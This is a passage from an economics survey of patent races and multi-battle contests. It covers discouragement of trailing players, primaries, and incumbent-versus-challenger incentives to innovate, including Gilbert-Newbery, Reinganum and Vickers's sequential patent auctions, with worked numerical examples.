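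A reward for finishing an intermediate stage can eliminate the gap in effort between the leader and the follower. In the models of this section, catching up gives a follower only a better chance at the final prize. Suppose instead that finishing the first stage of the two-stage race gives each firm something to sell, even if it finishes second. With quadratic costs and no discounting, if each firm earns one third of the final prize from this, the leader and follower both exert an effort of 0.44. If they earn more, the follower works harder than the leader and, since effort equals the hazard rate here, is more likely to make the next advance.

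## Contests fought battle by battle

In the stage races of Vickers and others, greater effort speeds progress and each success comes at a random date. Another branch of the theory leaves out time and has two players fight a series of separate battles. In each battle, they choose their efforts simultaneously, both pay for their efforts, and one wins. The overall winner is the first to win enough battles, as in a tennis match. Firms competing to set a technical standard are in a similar position if they must win one component technology after another.

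Economists usually decide each battle in one of two ways. In an all-pay auction, the player with the higher effort wins for certain, and the loser gets no money back. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, effort buys a share of the chance. If the players' efforts are x and y, the first player wins with probability

x^α / (x^α + y^α)

With α = 1, this is a lottery in which each unit of effort is a ticket. A lower α gives luck a larger role.

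How much a player spends on a battle depends on its stake, which is the value of its position after a win minus the value after a defeat. A follower is discouraged when its stake falls, and a best-of-three contest shows why the stake falls.

### Why the loser of the first battle quits

An all-pay auction has no equilibrium in fixed efforts, because at least one player would always want to outbid the other slightly or spend less. The players therefore randomise. If both have a stake of 1, each picks an effort uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An effort of 0.3 then wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its cost. The same is true of every other effort in the range, so both players expect zero profit. Arye Hillman and John Riley solved the case of unequal stakes in 1989. If the first player's stake, z₁, is larger than the second's, z₂, the first player expects to gain z₁ − z₂.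 The second expects to gain nothing and wins with probability z₂/(2z₁).

Suppose that the winner of a best-of-three contest gets a prize of 1 and that individual battles carry no reward. At 1–1 both players have a stake of 1, so each expects zero profit from the deciding battle. A player trailing 0–1 expects zero whether it wins or loses the second battle, because a win only takes it to the deciding battle. Its stake is therefore zero, so it quits, and the leader wins the prize without spending anything more. Both players foresee this, so they fight the first battle as if it were the whole contest, and together they spend an average of 1 on it.

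The trailing player quits because, even if it levelled the score, it would spend as much on the deciding battle, on average, as it could expect to win. This is true even though it would win that battle half the time.

### Prizes for single battles

Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, added a prize for each battle. In research, this might be a result that also cuts costs elsewhere in the business. Call the battle prize b. At 1–1 the stakes are now 1 + b for both players, who still expect no profit. At 0–1 the leader's stake is 1 + b and the trailing player's is b, so the trailing player wins the second battle with probability

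b / (2(1 + b))

This is about 4.5% if b = 0.1 and 17% if b = 0.5. The trailing player now fights but still expects no profit from it.

In a longer contest, a player two battles behind is more likely to win the next battle than a player one behind. Suppose the first player to win three battles takes the prize, and the score is 2–0. If the leader loses the next battle, it will still be ahead and its position will still be worth 1, so it has only the battle prize at stake. The same is true of the trailing player, so each wins half the time.

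Konrad and Kovenock conclude that even a large lead does not fully discourage the follower, which may catch up and win the final prize with "considerable" probability. The follower does keep fighting, but it rarely wins the contest unless the battle prizes are large. A follower that is 0–2 down must win an even battle, then a very uneven one at 1–2, and then another even one. Its chance of winning all three is 1.1% if b = 0.1 and 4.2% if b = 0.5, compared with 12.5% if coin tosses decided the battles.

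Only the winner of a battle gets the battle prize, so the prize adds the same amount to both players' stakes. Unlike the reward for finishing a stage in the two-stage race, it therefore cannot make the follower work harder than an equally strong leader.

### A tug-of-war with almost no fighting

In Konrad and Kovenock (2005), *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, each battle is an all-pay auction with no prize of its own, and the players discount the future. They fight in at most two adjacent positions, which the paper calls tipping states. If the players are equally strong, they fight only when they are level, and the winner of that battle then moves to victory unopposed, however many steps remain.

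The reason is the same as in the best-of-three contest. A player that is behind has to draw level before it can win, and the fight at that point would use up everything it could hope to gain. In Vickers's tug-of-war with quadratic costs, by contrast, the follower never stops fighting completely.

A small difference in strength can prevent even that one fight. If the players discount by 5% per battle and one values the prize 11% more than the other, the player who values it less gives up at the start, even though both are the same distance from victory. Strength matters more relative to position when players are more patient. As the discount rate approaches zero, the stronger player wins without effort from any position except one step from defeat.

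### How luck and rising costs soften the effect

Luck weakens discouragement because it leaves some expected profit in a tied contest. In *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, Klumpp and Polborn (2005) worked through a best-of-three Tullock contest with α = 1 and a prize of 1. At 1–1, each player spends ¼ and wins half the time, for an expected gain of ¼. At 0–1, winning the second battle is therefore worth ¼ to the trailing player and ¾ to the leader. The trailing player spends 3/64 and the leader 9/64, so the leader wins the second battle 75% of the time and the contest 87.5% of the time.

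With α = 0.5 the leader spends only 1.7 times as much as the follower. This case also covers a lottery with convex costs, where e tickets cost e². Spending x then buys x^0.5 tickets, so the contest is the same as one with α = 0.5 and costs proportional to effort. Convex costs and extra luck therefore have the same effect here, and both help the follower.

| How the players fight a best-of-three | First winner also wins the second battle | First winner wins the contest |
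|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 100% | 100% |
| All-pay auction with battle prizes of 0.5 | 83% | 92% |
| Tullock contest, α = 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Tullock contest, α = 0.5 | 56% | 78% |
| Equal efforts in every battle | 50% | 75% |

The last row gives the first winner's advantage if nobody becomes discouraged. In the noisiest of these contests, discouragement adds only three percentage points to that advantage.

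Unequal effort adds far more to the first winner's advantage in a long contest. Klumpp and Polborn calculated that in a best-of-49 contest, the winner of the first battle wins overall 90.5% of the time with α = 1 and 75% of the time with α = 0.5. With equal efforts, the first winner would win overall about 56% of the time, because one win out of 49 matters little in itself.

Uncertainty about costs also weakens the effect, according to the review of earlier work in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026). If either player might have the lower costs in the deciding battle, both can expect some profit from reaching it, so the trailing player has a reason to level the score.

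The effect persists in contests with a deadline. Ryvkin (2022), in *To Fight or to Give Up?*, studied two players whose performance depends on effort and luck and who see each other's positions in real time. Whoever is ahead at a fixed date wins. Effort is high while they are tied and collapses quickly once one of them leads. As a result, a larger prize or more able players do not necessarily raise total effort. Ryvkin proposes splitting the contest as one remedy.

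### Early contests in American primaries

Klumpp and Polborn built their model to explain why US presidential candidates spend so much on the first few state primaries. In 1980 George Bush and Ronald Reagan each spent about three quarters of their campaign budgets in states that voted before March 31, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates to the Republican convention. In the model with 49 equal primaries, candidates on average spend three quarters of their total in the first two primaries if α = 1, and in the first seven if α = 0.5.

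The candidates also spend less when the battles are spread over time. In the best-of-three contest with α = 1, they spend a combined 0.64 of the prize, compared with 0.75 if all three battles take place at once. In *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta (2025) tested the prediction of lower spending in the laboratory.

Klumpp and Polborn looked at ten nomination races between 1976 and 2004 in which no sitting president took part. The New Hampshire winner became the nominee in six of them. If candidate quality alone explained this, the nominee should do equally well in early and late primaries. Their table shows seven races in which the nominee won a larger share of the April and May primaries than of the earlier ones, although they report six in the text.

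This fits the model but supports it only weakly. Late primaries become easier to win whenever rivals withdraw, and rivals may withdraw because their donors have left or because voters like to back a winner. Most of the races also began with more than two candidates, while the model has only two.

### When the follower is the stronger player

When the players differ in strength, the one with fewer wins may be the favourite. In Konrad and Kovenock's race without battle prizes, the player with the advantage is the one whose value for the prize, divided by the number of battles that player still needs to win, is higher.

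Suppose the prize is worth 1 to the stronger player, who needs six more wins, and 0.8 to the weaker player, who needs five. Dividing each value by the number of wins needed gives 0.167 and 0.16, so the stronger player has the advantage even though it is behind, and it wins the next battle 60% of the time. Having higher costs is equivalent to valuing the prize less, so a player that pays 25% more per unit of effort is in the same position as one that values the prize at 0.8 instead of 1.

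Long contests magnify differences in how much the players value the prize. In a single all-pay battle, a player that values the prize half as much as its rival still wins a quarter of the time. In a best-of-three contest, the same player quits before the first battle. In a contest that requires ten wins, a player quits at the start if it values the prize at most 90% as much as its rival does.

The same thing happens when luck affects who wins each battle. Klumpp and Polborn considered a best-of-19 contest with α = 1 in which one candidate gets 20% more effect from each dollar. That candidate would win a single primary 55% of the time but would win the whole contest 97% of the time.

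If the weaker candidate wins the first primary, the stronger one fights back, spending 0.189 on the second primary against the weaker candidate's 0.129 and winning it 64% of the time. This is action-reaction, judged by who is more likely to win the next primary. But if the stronger candidate loses the second primary too, it cuts its spending to 0.056 while its rival spends 0.173, and its chance of winning the next one falls to 28%.

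In these examples, the follower has the advantage because it is stronger, not because it is behind, and a small deficit offsets only part of its greater strength. This also requires the players to know which of them is stronger. Klumpp and Polborn warn that if they don't, a few lucky wins may persuade both that the weaker candidate is the better campaigner, and the resulting momentum could help that candidate win.

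### Leads that a single defeat wipes out

Deng and colleagues ask which rules produce discouragement. They allow for luck in each battle by using a class of contests that includes Tullock contests with α up to 1. They find that in a tug-of-war, the leader's chance of final victory approaches certainty as its lead grows, even if it still needs many more wins. The players' total effort falls short of the prize's value by at least a fixed share of that value, however long the contest.

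They trace this to a property they call exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins matters, not their order. A win in the first battle therefore counts as much as a win in the latest, so early luck has a lasting effect. Best-of-three contests and tugs-of-war both have this property.

In a contest that goes to the first player to win a given number of battles in a row, one defeat cancels the leader's whole run and puts its rival ahead. In the shortest version, two wins in a row are enough. With a prize of 1 and α = 1, the leader's stake after the first battle is 18/19 and the trailing player's is 9/19. The leader wins the second battle two times in three and the contest 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% in a best-of-three. The trailing player has more to fight for than in a best-of-three because a win puts it in front instead of levelling the score.

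A lead of any given size is worth almost nothing if the contest requires a very long run of wins. Deng and colleagues prove that as the required run grows, the leader's chance of final victory approaches one half and total effort approaches the full value of the prize. Yet the leader always has the larger stake in the next battle and is more likely to win it. A contest can therefore show increasing dominance in every battle even though the lead repeatedly switches from one player to the other.

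## Whether the incumbent or the challenger has more to gain

Two firms can have different stakes in a race before either has done any research, because an established firm, or incumbent, already earns profits in the market that the discovery would change. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that this makes the incumbent less eager to innovate than a challenger. Suppose a monopolist's present product is worth 60 to it and an improved one would be worth 100. The monopolist would gain only 40 from the improvement, because the new profits would replace the old ones. A newcomer that could take over the whole market with the same improvement would gain 100. Economists call this the replacement effect.

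Arrow's comparison leaves out what the monopolist loses if somebody else innovates first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made that loss central to their 1982 article, *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, and reached the opposite conclusion. Vickers splits their argument into two premises, both of which soon drew criticism: the incumbent has more to gain from winning the patent than the challenger has, and the firm with more to gain wins it.

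### The patent as an entry ticket

Gilbert and Newbery treated the race as an auction in which the patent goes to the firm willing to spend most on research. Suppose the challenger can enter the market only with the patent. If the incumbent wins, it stays a monopolist and earns 100. If the challenger wins, the incumbent earns 40 and the challenger 30. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 100 − 40 = 60, and the challenger up to 30. If only the winner pays, the incumbent gets the patent for 30 and is left with 70, more than the 40 it would earn if the challenger won.

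Write V for the monopoly profit, and V_I and V_C for what the incumbent and the challenger earn if the challenger wins. The incumbent bids more when V − V_I > V_C, which is the same as

V > V_I + V_C

This is the joint-profit effect for a single innovation. It holds whenever competition reduces the two firms' total profits, here from 100 to 70. The size of the difference doesn't matter in an auction, so Fudenberg and colleagues group this model with those in which any advantage, however small, is enough for preemption.

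If the new technology is no better than what the incumbent already has, the incumbent buys the patent and does not use it, which is the purest case of preemptive patenting. If the innovation is drastic, meaning the winner has the market to itself, an incumbent that loses the race earns nothing. Both firms would then pay up to 100 for the patent, and the joint-profit effect disappears.

Vickers shows that the result also depends on having only one patent and one incumbent. In a standard model in which identical firms choose how much to produce, a monopolist might earn 36, each of two firms 16, and each of three firms 9. A monopolist loses 20 if a challenger enters, so it outbids a challenger that would gain 16. But if either of two patents would let the challenger in, the monopolist would have to buy both for a total of 32, so it does better to accept entry. Preemption is more likely to be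 profitable if competition after entry would be fierce, because entry then costs the monopolist more and brings the challenger less.

With two incumbents, each loses 7 if a third firm enters, and the entrant gains 9, so neither incumbent will outbid it. Each would also like the other to pay for keeping the entrant out, which further weakens their efforts when the outcome of research is uncertain. Together they lose 14, so a joint research venture would outbid the entrant. If the cost saving is large, each incumbent also wants an advantage over the other and will outbid the entrant without a joint venture.

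Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, attacked the premise that the incumbent has more to gain, because it relies on the assumption that firms can't sell patents. In the first example, if the challenger wins, the two firms earn 70 as competitors but could earn 100 if one bought the other's patent. If they do this and split the extra 30 equally, the challenger ends up with 45 and the incumbent with 55. The incumbent then gains only 45 from winning the patent rather than losing it, the same as the challenger. With equal stakes, the firm that is better at research wins. The market still ends up as a monopoly, but an inefficient incumbent no longer wins the patent by outspending a more efficient rival.

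Gilbert and Newbery replied that firms able to trade patents could also trade research inputs, so the incumbent could buy the rival's superior inputs and then preempt it. Vickers thought their original argument held in most cases, though mainly for other reasons. His reasons were that competition authorities would probably block a patent deal that created a monopoly, and that experience often makes the incumbent at least as good at research as its rival. He allowed for exceptions, such as an oil company facing rivals in nuclear energy.

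### Why uncertainty can favour the challenger

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, which Reinganum published in 1983, disputes the premise that the firm with more to gain wins. Reinganum replaced the auction with a memoryless race of the Lee and Wilde type, in which a firm's effort x is its hazard rate and costs c(x) a year. Suppose the innovation is drastic and worth V to whoever makes it. The incumbent earns a profit of π a year until then. The two firms' expected profits are

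Π_I = (π + x_I·V − c(x_I)) / (r + x_I + x_C)

Π_C = (x_C·V − c(x_C)) / (r + x_I + x_C)

As in Lee and Wilde's race, setting the derivatives to zero makes marginal cost equal to the prize minus the value of still being in the race:

c′(x_I) = V − Π_I

c′(x_C) = V − Π_C

These conditions have the same form, and the firms differ only in the π in the incumbent's profit. This π makes the race more valuable to the incumbent, so the incumbent gains less from ending it. Since marginal cost rises with effort, the incumbent therefore exerts less effort than the challenger.

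Vickers proves this by contradiction. If the incumbent worked at least as hard as the challenger, the two conditions would imply that its expected profit was no higher than the challenger's. But the incumbent could copy the challenger's effort. It would then have the same costs and chance of winning, face a rival that works no harder than the challenger's rival does, and collect π as well. Its expected profit must therefore be higher, which is a contradiction. So the challenger works harder and is more likely to make the discovery.

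If the innovation is not drastic, the challenger's prize is V_C instead of V, and the incumbent keeps V_I if it loses the race. The joint-profit effect then opposes the replacement effect. Reinganum showed that the challenger still invests more than the incumbent if the innovation is close enough to drastic.

Whether the incumbent or the challenger has more to gain also depends on the speed of research. In the table, the discount rate is 10% and V = 1. In one row, a drastic innovation doubles the value of a monopoly that now earns 0.05 a year. In the other, the patent is for a technology no better than the incumbent's own, and the monopoly already earns 0.1 a year. If the incumbent loses that race, it is left with 0.4 and the challenger gets 0.3, as in the auction example.

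| Incumbent's chance of making the discovery | Effort costs ½x² | Effort costs 2.5x² |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic innovation | 49% | 46% |
| Technology no better than the incumbent's | 56% | 42% |

For the drastic innovation, the reversal occurs but is small. In the other case, the incumbent is the favourite when research is cheap and the average wait is about two years, but the challenger is the favourite when research costs five times as much and the average wait exceeds eleven years.

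In the auction, somebody is certain to get the patent, so the incumbent compares winning with losing, a difference of V − V_I = 0.6. In the race, it compares winning now with continuing the race, a difference of V − Π_I. When the challenger is likely to succeed soon, continuing is little better than losing. When the challenger's success is probably a decade away, the incumbent can expect years of monopoly profit whatever it does, and a patent it would never use adds little. Gilbert and Newbery's argument therefore fits best when a rival's success is imminent.

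### The exchange over who moves first

Reinganum attributed the difference in results to Gilbert and Newbery's assumption that the outcome of research is certain. In the *American Economic Review* in 1984, Gilbert and Newbery answered that the order of moves was responsible. Their incumbent could commit to a level of research before the challenger chose, while Reinganum's firms chose simultaneously. They gave an example in which the firms moved simultaneously, research involved no uncertainty, and the challenger was more likely to win. Reinganum replied that the challenger might just as well move first, since the incumbent may not know the challenger exists until it invests.

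Vickers concluded that Reinganum had overstated the role of uncertainty but had found a genuine reason for incumbents to invest less. He also noticed that when both firms lose what they bid, as they would in real research, moving first is a disadvantage for the incumbent, which is strange in a model of a race. Suppose the stakes are again 60 for the incumbent and 30 for the challenger. If the incumbent bids first, it has to spend 30 to keep the challenger out. If the challenger bids first, it bids nothing, because the incumbent would top any bid it could afford, and the incumbent gets the patent for almost nothing. If they bid simultaneously, this is the all-pay auction of the previous section, and the challenger wins one time in four.

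Vickers thought the dispute was partly artificial because each firm had only one move. He proposed letting the firms take turns, as in the 1985 race model he wrote with Harris. The outcome then depends much less on who moves first, and moving first is never a disadvantage.

### A race to stop the other firm

An incumbent that only wants to keep its monopoly has to stop the challenger from getting the patent, but it does equally well whether it gets the patent itself or nobody does. In *Patent Races and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1985), Harris and Vickers adapted their model of a race without luck to this case. If the challenger wins, it gains V_A and the incumbent loses V_B. They left out discounting to keep the problem solvable.

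As in the ordinary race, each player's distance from the finish falls into bands, and the player in the nearer band has control. An ordinary competitor's bands get narrower with distance, because a player far from the finish has to save most of the prize's value for the rest of the race. The incumbent's bands are all as wide as the distance it could cover in one move by spending V_B, because it can stop once it reaches a band where the challenger gives up, and so has nothing to save for.

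In Osborne's small race, an ordinary competitor's bands end at two, four, five and six steps, but an incumbent that would lose as much as the prize is worth has bands that end at two, four, six, eight and so on. If this incumbent is eight steps away and moves first, it can shut out a challenger only six steps away. It jumps two steps, and the challenger stays where it is because it sees that the incumbent would answer every advance with another jump.

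After that, neither firm does any research and the invention never appears. If the patent also has some value to the incumbent, the incumbent continues until it completes the invention when it is close enough for this to be profitable, and otherwise does no research.

Vickers points out that the incumbent can win in this way even if it is further from the finish, worse at research and has less to lose than the challenger has to gain. Preemption therefore doesn't require the joint-profit condition, but the incumbent's threat still has to be visible and affordable, as in the ordinary race. Vickers could not fully solve the version with discounting, but discounting would also weaken the threat, because an incumbent that cares less about distant losses has less reason to stop a victory many years away.

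### Hard disks and the cost of replacing one's own product

The theory allows for both effects, so their sizes have to be estimated from data. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured them in the market for hard disk drives, where successively smaller drives replaced larger ones. In an earlier draft, Igami (2013) reported that over several such changes, only about half the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did adopted it about two years later than the entrants.

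Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998, using 259 yearly observations of firms from trade reports. He first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and hence how much an incumbent's new drives would reduce sales of its old ones. From this and production costs, he calculated the profits each type of firm would make with any given number of competitors. Then, assuming that firms anticipated one another's moves, he estimated the costs of adopting the new size that best explained when they entered, adopted or left.

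With the model fitted, he could switch off one motive at a time. Incumbents had strong reasons to preempt and could adopt the new size much more cheaply than entrants. But the replacement effect held them back, and it explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

This is good evidence that the replacement effect can outweigh preemption, but incumbents in this market had less reason to preempt than the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model. There were many of them, and adopting the 3.5-inch drive gave a firm no right to exclude others, so adopting it early could not preserve a monopoly.

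The best-known rival explanation is that large organisations are slow to change, as Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) from studies of the same industry. Igami answers that much of this apparent inertia may be a reasonable reluctance to compete with one's own product. His estimate allows for other causes, and it depends on his model, which has several equilibria for some states of the industry, so he had to select one. He also gave potential entrants a single year to enter or give up, and acknowledged that incumbents might have stronger reasons to preempt if entrants could wait.

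### Intel with and without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied Intel and AMD, which together sold about 95% of the processors for personal computers. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, production costs, sales, research spending and processor speed. They estimated what buyers would pay for speed and how effectively each firm turned research into faster chips. In their model, both firms and buyers look ahead. They then simulated the industry without AMD.

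As a monopolist, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster, so an improvement of 10% a quarter would have become about 10.4%. Prices would have been 50% higher, and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

The replacement effect is weak here because processors are durable. A monopolist selling a product people buy every week loses a steady income when it replaces that product, but Intel earned nothing more from a processor it had already sold, and the old processor competed with its next one. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel had to keep improving its chips to sell new ones. Without AMD, it would have earned more on each upgrade.

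Goettler and Gordon note that the result depends on the industry. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, a monopolist would have innovated less than the two firms did. The result also depends on how much of an advantage a lagging firm has in catching up. Two firms innovate faster than a monopolist when this advantage is moderate, but slower when it is absent or very large. The simulation also does not test preemption, because Intel without AMD has no challenger to shut out.

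Weakening a rival can have a different effect from removing it. In Goettler and Gordon's model, innovation was highest when AMD was shut out of half the market, and consumers were best off when it was shut out of 40%. The gains from faster progress could therefore outweigh higher prices, but only while AMD remained a competitor. Igami and Uetake (2016) were more cautious about concentration. They studied the hard disk industry, where the number of makers had fallen from about a dozen to three in twenty years. In their simulations, the best policy was to block mergers once five or fewer firms remained.

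In *Standing on the Shoulders of Babies*, Cabral and Polak (2012) suggest that ease of imitation is one reason for such differences. In their model, buyers pay a premium b for the dominant firm's product, and a firm that fails to innovate can copy a successful rival, but its copy is worth l less. Each firm pays ½x² for a chance x of success. If b rises from 0 to 0.2, the dominant firm does more research and its rival less, and total effort falls.

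When copying is hard (l = 0.9), the chance that at least one firm succeeds still rises, from 72% to 83%, because the firms duplicate each other's work less often. When copying is easier (l = 0.5), it falls from 56% to 54%. The dominant firm has an 80% chance of innovating when copying is hard, against 14% for its rival. When copying is easier, the chances are 45% and 16%.

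## Many innovations in a row and who wins the next one

A firm that wins a patent starts the next race from a better position, and its rival starts from a worse one. If the firms foresee this, what they will pay for one patent depends on later patents. Vickers modelled a series of patent races in the last chapter of his thesis and returned to the subject in his 1986 article.

Two firms sell the same product and differ only in their unit costs. At the start of each period, they bid for a patent on a technology cheaper than any in use, as in Gilbert and Newbery's auction. The winner pays the most that its rival would have bid, and the rival keeps its old technology. A follower that wins therefore leapfrogs the leader. The firms then sell their product for one period before the next patent comes up. The number of patents is fixed, and both firms look ahead to the last one when they bid.

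### The last patent

Write π(a, b) for the profit that a firm with unit cost a earns in one period when its rival's unit cost is b. Suppose the last patent offers a cost of c₀, the leader's present cost is c₁ and the follower's is c₂, the highest of the three. Each firm will bid up to the difference between its profit if it wins and its profit if it loses:

follower's stake = π(c₀, c₁) − π(c₂, c₀)

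leader's stake = π(c₀, c₂) − π(c₁, c₀)

The follower's stake is larger if

π(c₀, c₁) + π(c₁, c₀) > π(c₀, c₂) + π(c₂, c₀)

The left side is the firms' combined profit if the follower wins, because the old leader then becomes the less efficient firm, with cost c₁. The right side is their combined profit if the leader wins and the follower keeps cost c₂. So the follower wins if combined profits are higher when the less efficient firm's costs are lower. Vickers calls this assumption "egalitarian" and shows that if it holds for every patent and every gap, the follower wins every time.

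Whether it holds depends on how the firms compete for customers. In one example, the price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and the more efficient firm has a unit cost of 0.20. Under Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and a firm with unit cost a whose rival has unit cost b earns a profit of π(a, b) = ((1 − 2a + b)/3)². Under Bertrand competition, the firms choose prices, and the more efficient firm takes the whole market by charging just under its rival's cost.

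| Less efficient firm's cost | Cournot: better firm's profit | Cournot: other firm's profit | Cournot: combined | Bertrand: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.135 | 0.0375 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.0700 |
| 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.139 | 0.1500 |

Suppose the leader's cost is now 0.25, the follower's is 0.30, and the patent would lower the winner's cost to 0.20. Under Cournot competition, combined profits will be 0.135 if the follower wins and 0.130 if the leader does. The follower will bid up to 0.040 and the leader up to 0.036, so the follower gets the patent. But if the follower's cost is 0.50, combined profits will be 0.139 if the leader wins and still 0.135 if the follower does. The leader will then bid up to 0.080 and the follower up to 0.076, so the leader gets the patent.

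A small cost disadvantage mostly means that part of the output costs more to make. A large one leaves the better firm close to a monopoly, and a near-monopoly is profitable. For a demand curve P = A − Q, Vickers works out where the line falls when both firms stay in business whoever wins. If the leader's present cost is c, the follower's is higher by b, and the patent cuts the leader's cost by s, the follower has the larger stake when

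2(A − c) > 5b + 8s

In the example, the follower wins as long as its cost is below 0.47. If its cost is 0.30, it wins as long as the patent saves the leader less than about 0.16. Under Cournot competition, the follower therefore wins only when the cost gap and the innovation are both modest.

### Working back through the series

Vickers extends the result to earlier patents by induction. If the follower wins every patent from the next one on, whoever wins today's patent becomes the leader and so loses the next one. Whichever firm wins today, one firm will then hold today's technology and the other will hold the next. Today's result can therefore affect the firms' combined payoff in only two ways.

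Who wins today's patent affects combined profits in the period before the next patent, which by assumption are higher if the follower wins. It also affects the price of the next patent, which is what the leader in that race would have paid. A leader gains more from keeping its lead when its rival is weaker, so the next patent costs more if today's leader wins and its rival falls further behind. Both effects make the combined payoff higher if the follower wins, so the follower has the larger stake today. Since the follower also wins the last patent, the same argument applies to each earlier patent, back to the first.

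Suppose that after the patent for 0.20 comes a last one for 0.15, and the firms again start at 0.25 and 0.30. The second patent sells for 0.038 if the follower wins the first, and for 0.049 if the leader does. This saving of 0.011 increases the gap by which the follower's stake in the first patent exceeds the leader's, from 0.005 without a second patent to 0.016 with one. Foresight therefore strengthens action-reaction in this example. Discounting makes the saving on the second patent count for less but does not reverse its effect.

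The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The follower with a cost of 0.50 would lose the patent for 0.20 if it were the only one. If the patent for 0.15 follows, the leader could win both, but it would have to pay 0.088 for the second, because a follower that earns almost nothing will bid nearly all it could gain. The firms' combined payoff over the two periods is 0.214 if the leader wins the first patent and 0.249 if the follower does, so the follower wins it even though the condition fails.

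### Why price competition produces a lasting leader

Under Bertrand competition, combined profits rise from 0.0375 to 0.07 as the gap widens from 0.05 to 0.10. The leader takes all of this profit, so it wins the patent because it will pay up to 0.07, while the follower will pay only up to 0.0375.

Vickers shows that under Bertrand competition the leader also wins every later patent. Reversing the condition for action-reaction is not enough to prove this in general, because the leader must outbid the follower each time, and the follower will pay more to escape a worse position. This problem does not arise under Bertrand competition, because the less efficient firm earns nothing however large the gap is.

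A follower that never wins still costs the leader money, because the leader must outbid it for each patent. Take a leader with a starting unit cost of 0.25, a follower with 0.30, and two successive patents that lower unit cost to 0.20 and then 0.15. The leader wins both patents and earns 0.175 over the two periods before paying for them, but it spends 0.1125 on them, nearly two thirds of that profit.

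Fierce competition for customers can therefore produce a lasting leader, while softer competition lets the lead change hands. Vickers attributes this to how much a firm loses when a rival overtakes it. A Cournot firm still makes a profit in second place and can regain the lead later, so it doesn't fight very hard to stay ahead. A Bertrand firm fights harder because it loses all its profit when overtaken. For a single patent, Vickers also considered levels of competition between Cournot and Bertrand, and found that the leader's stake rises relative to the follower's as competition becomes fiercer.

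He linked this to Joseph Schumpeter's idea that some market power today may bring progress later. Under Cournot competition, the price keeps falling as the firms take turns to innovate, whereas under Bertrand competition the leader's costs fall but the price may not. But consumers never benefit from the softer Cournot competition in the example, because the Bertrand price stays at the follower's cost of 0.30 and the Cournot price would still be 0.33 if both firms' costs fell to zero. Consumers can benefit when costs have more room to fall. If the firms had started with costs of 0.55 and 0.60, the Cournot price would drop below the Bertrand price after four patents that each cut the lowest cost by 0.05.

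Vickers presented the link between the type of competition and the pattern of leadership as a conjecture for further study, and later work supports that caution. In *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987) studied a similar series of auctions for patents on better products, with firms that choose prices. In their model, the leader may persist or be overthrown, depending on the innovations, so price competition does not always produce a permanent leader. When products differ in quality, the firm with the worse product may still make money by selling to buyers who want something cheaper.

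### What the auction leaves out

In the Cournot example, the follower is certain to win the auction even though its stake is only 0.005 larger. In a race with uncertain research, such a small difference would give it only slightly better odds.

The auction also fixes the date of each innovation. One new technology arrives every period whatever the firms do, so a leader cannot delay the next one by doing less research. This removes the replacement effect, because the leader's current technology will be out of date next period anyway.

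Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extends this effect to a series of innovations with uncertain dates. Each innovation gives its owner a monopoly until somebody makes the next one. As in her model of a single race, the incumbent does less research than any challenger. With n firms, its chance of making the next innovation is therefore less than 1/n, and it usually loses its position soon.

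Vickers simplified this to an unending series in which every innovation brings the same monopoly profit, m a year. The incumbent then does no research at all, because another success would give it only what it already has. If effort costs ½x² and the discount rate is r, each of the n − 1 challengers works at the rate x that solves

(n − ½)x² + rx − m = 0

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.1, a single challenger works at a rate of 0.23, so a monopoly lasts 4.4 years on average. Three challengers each work less, at 0.16, but together they cut the average to 2.1 years. A challenger always wins in this model, whereas the incumbent and the challenger would have equal stakes in an auction for a drastic innovation.

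Leapfrogging is also an assumption in Vickers's model, and a follower might instead have to catch up before it could overtake. Delbono (1989), in *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races*, allowed for innovations too small to put the follower in front and for profits that depend on the firms' past technologies. He found conditions under which the lead grows and others under which the follower gradually erodes it.

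### When effort is continuous and the gap moves by chance

Budd and colleagues replaced the auction with continuous competition. At every moment, two firms choose how hard to work, and the gap between them moves partly at random and partly in response to their efforts. Their main finding is that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' joint payoff.

With quadratic costs, the reason takes only a few lines. Let g be firm 1's lead, which is negative if firm 1 is behind. Let W₁(g) and W₂(g) be the values of the firms' positions, and suppose effort x costs ½x² and moves the gap at rate x. As in the tug-of-war, each firm's effort equals what it gains from moving the gap its way:

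x₁ = dW₁/dg and x₂ = −dW₂/dg

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

x₁ − x₂ = d(W₁ + W₂)/dg

So firm 1 works harder than firm 2 whenever a larger lead for firm 1 would raise the joint payoff. The same comparison determines who wins Vickers's auction, but here a small difference in joint payoffs gives one firm only a slight advantage.

The joint payoff is the firms' profits from selling the product minus the cost of effort, so it can rise because they earn more or spend less. The joint-profit effect concerns only the earnings. In the Cournot example, with the better firm's cost at 0.20, combined profits fall as the gap grows to 0.16 and rise after that, so the joint-profit effect alone would narrow small gaps and widen large ones. Under Bertrand competition, it would widen every gap until the leader could charge the full monopoly price.

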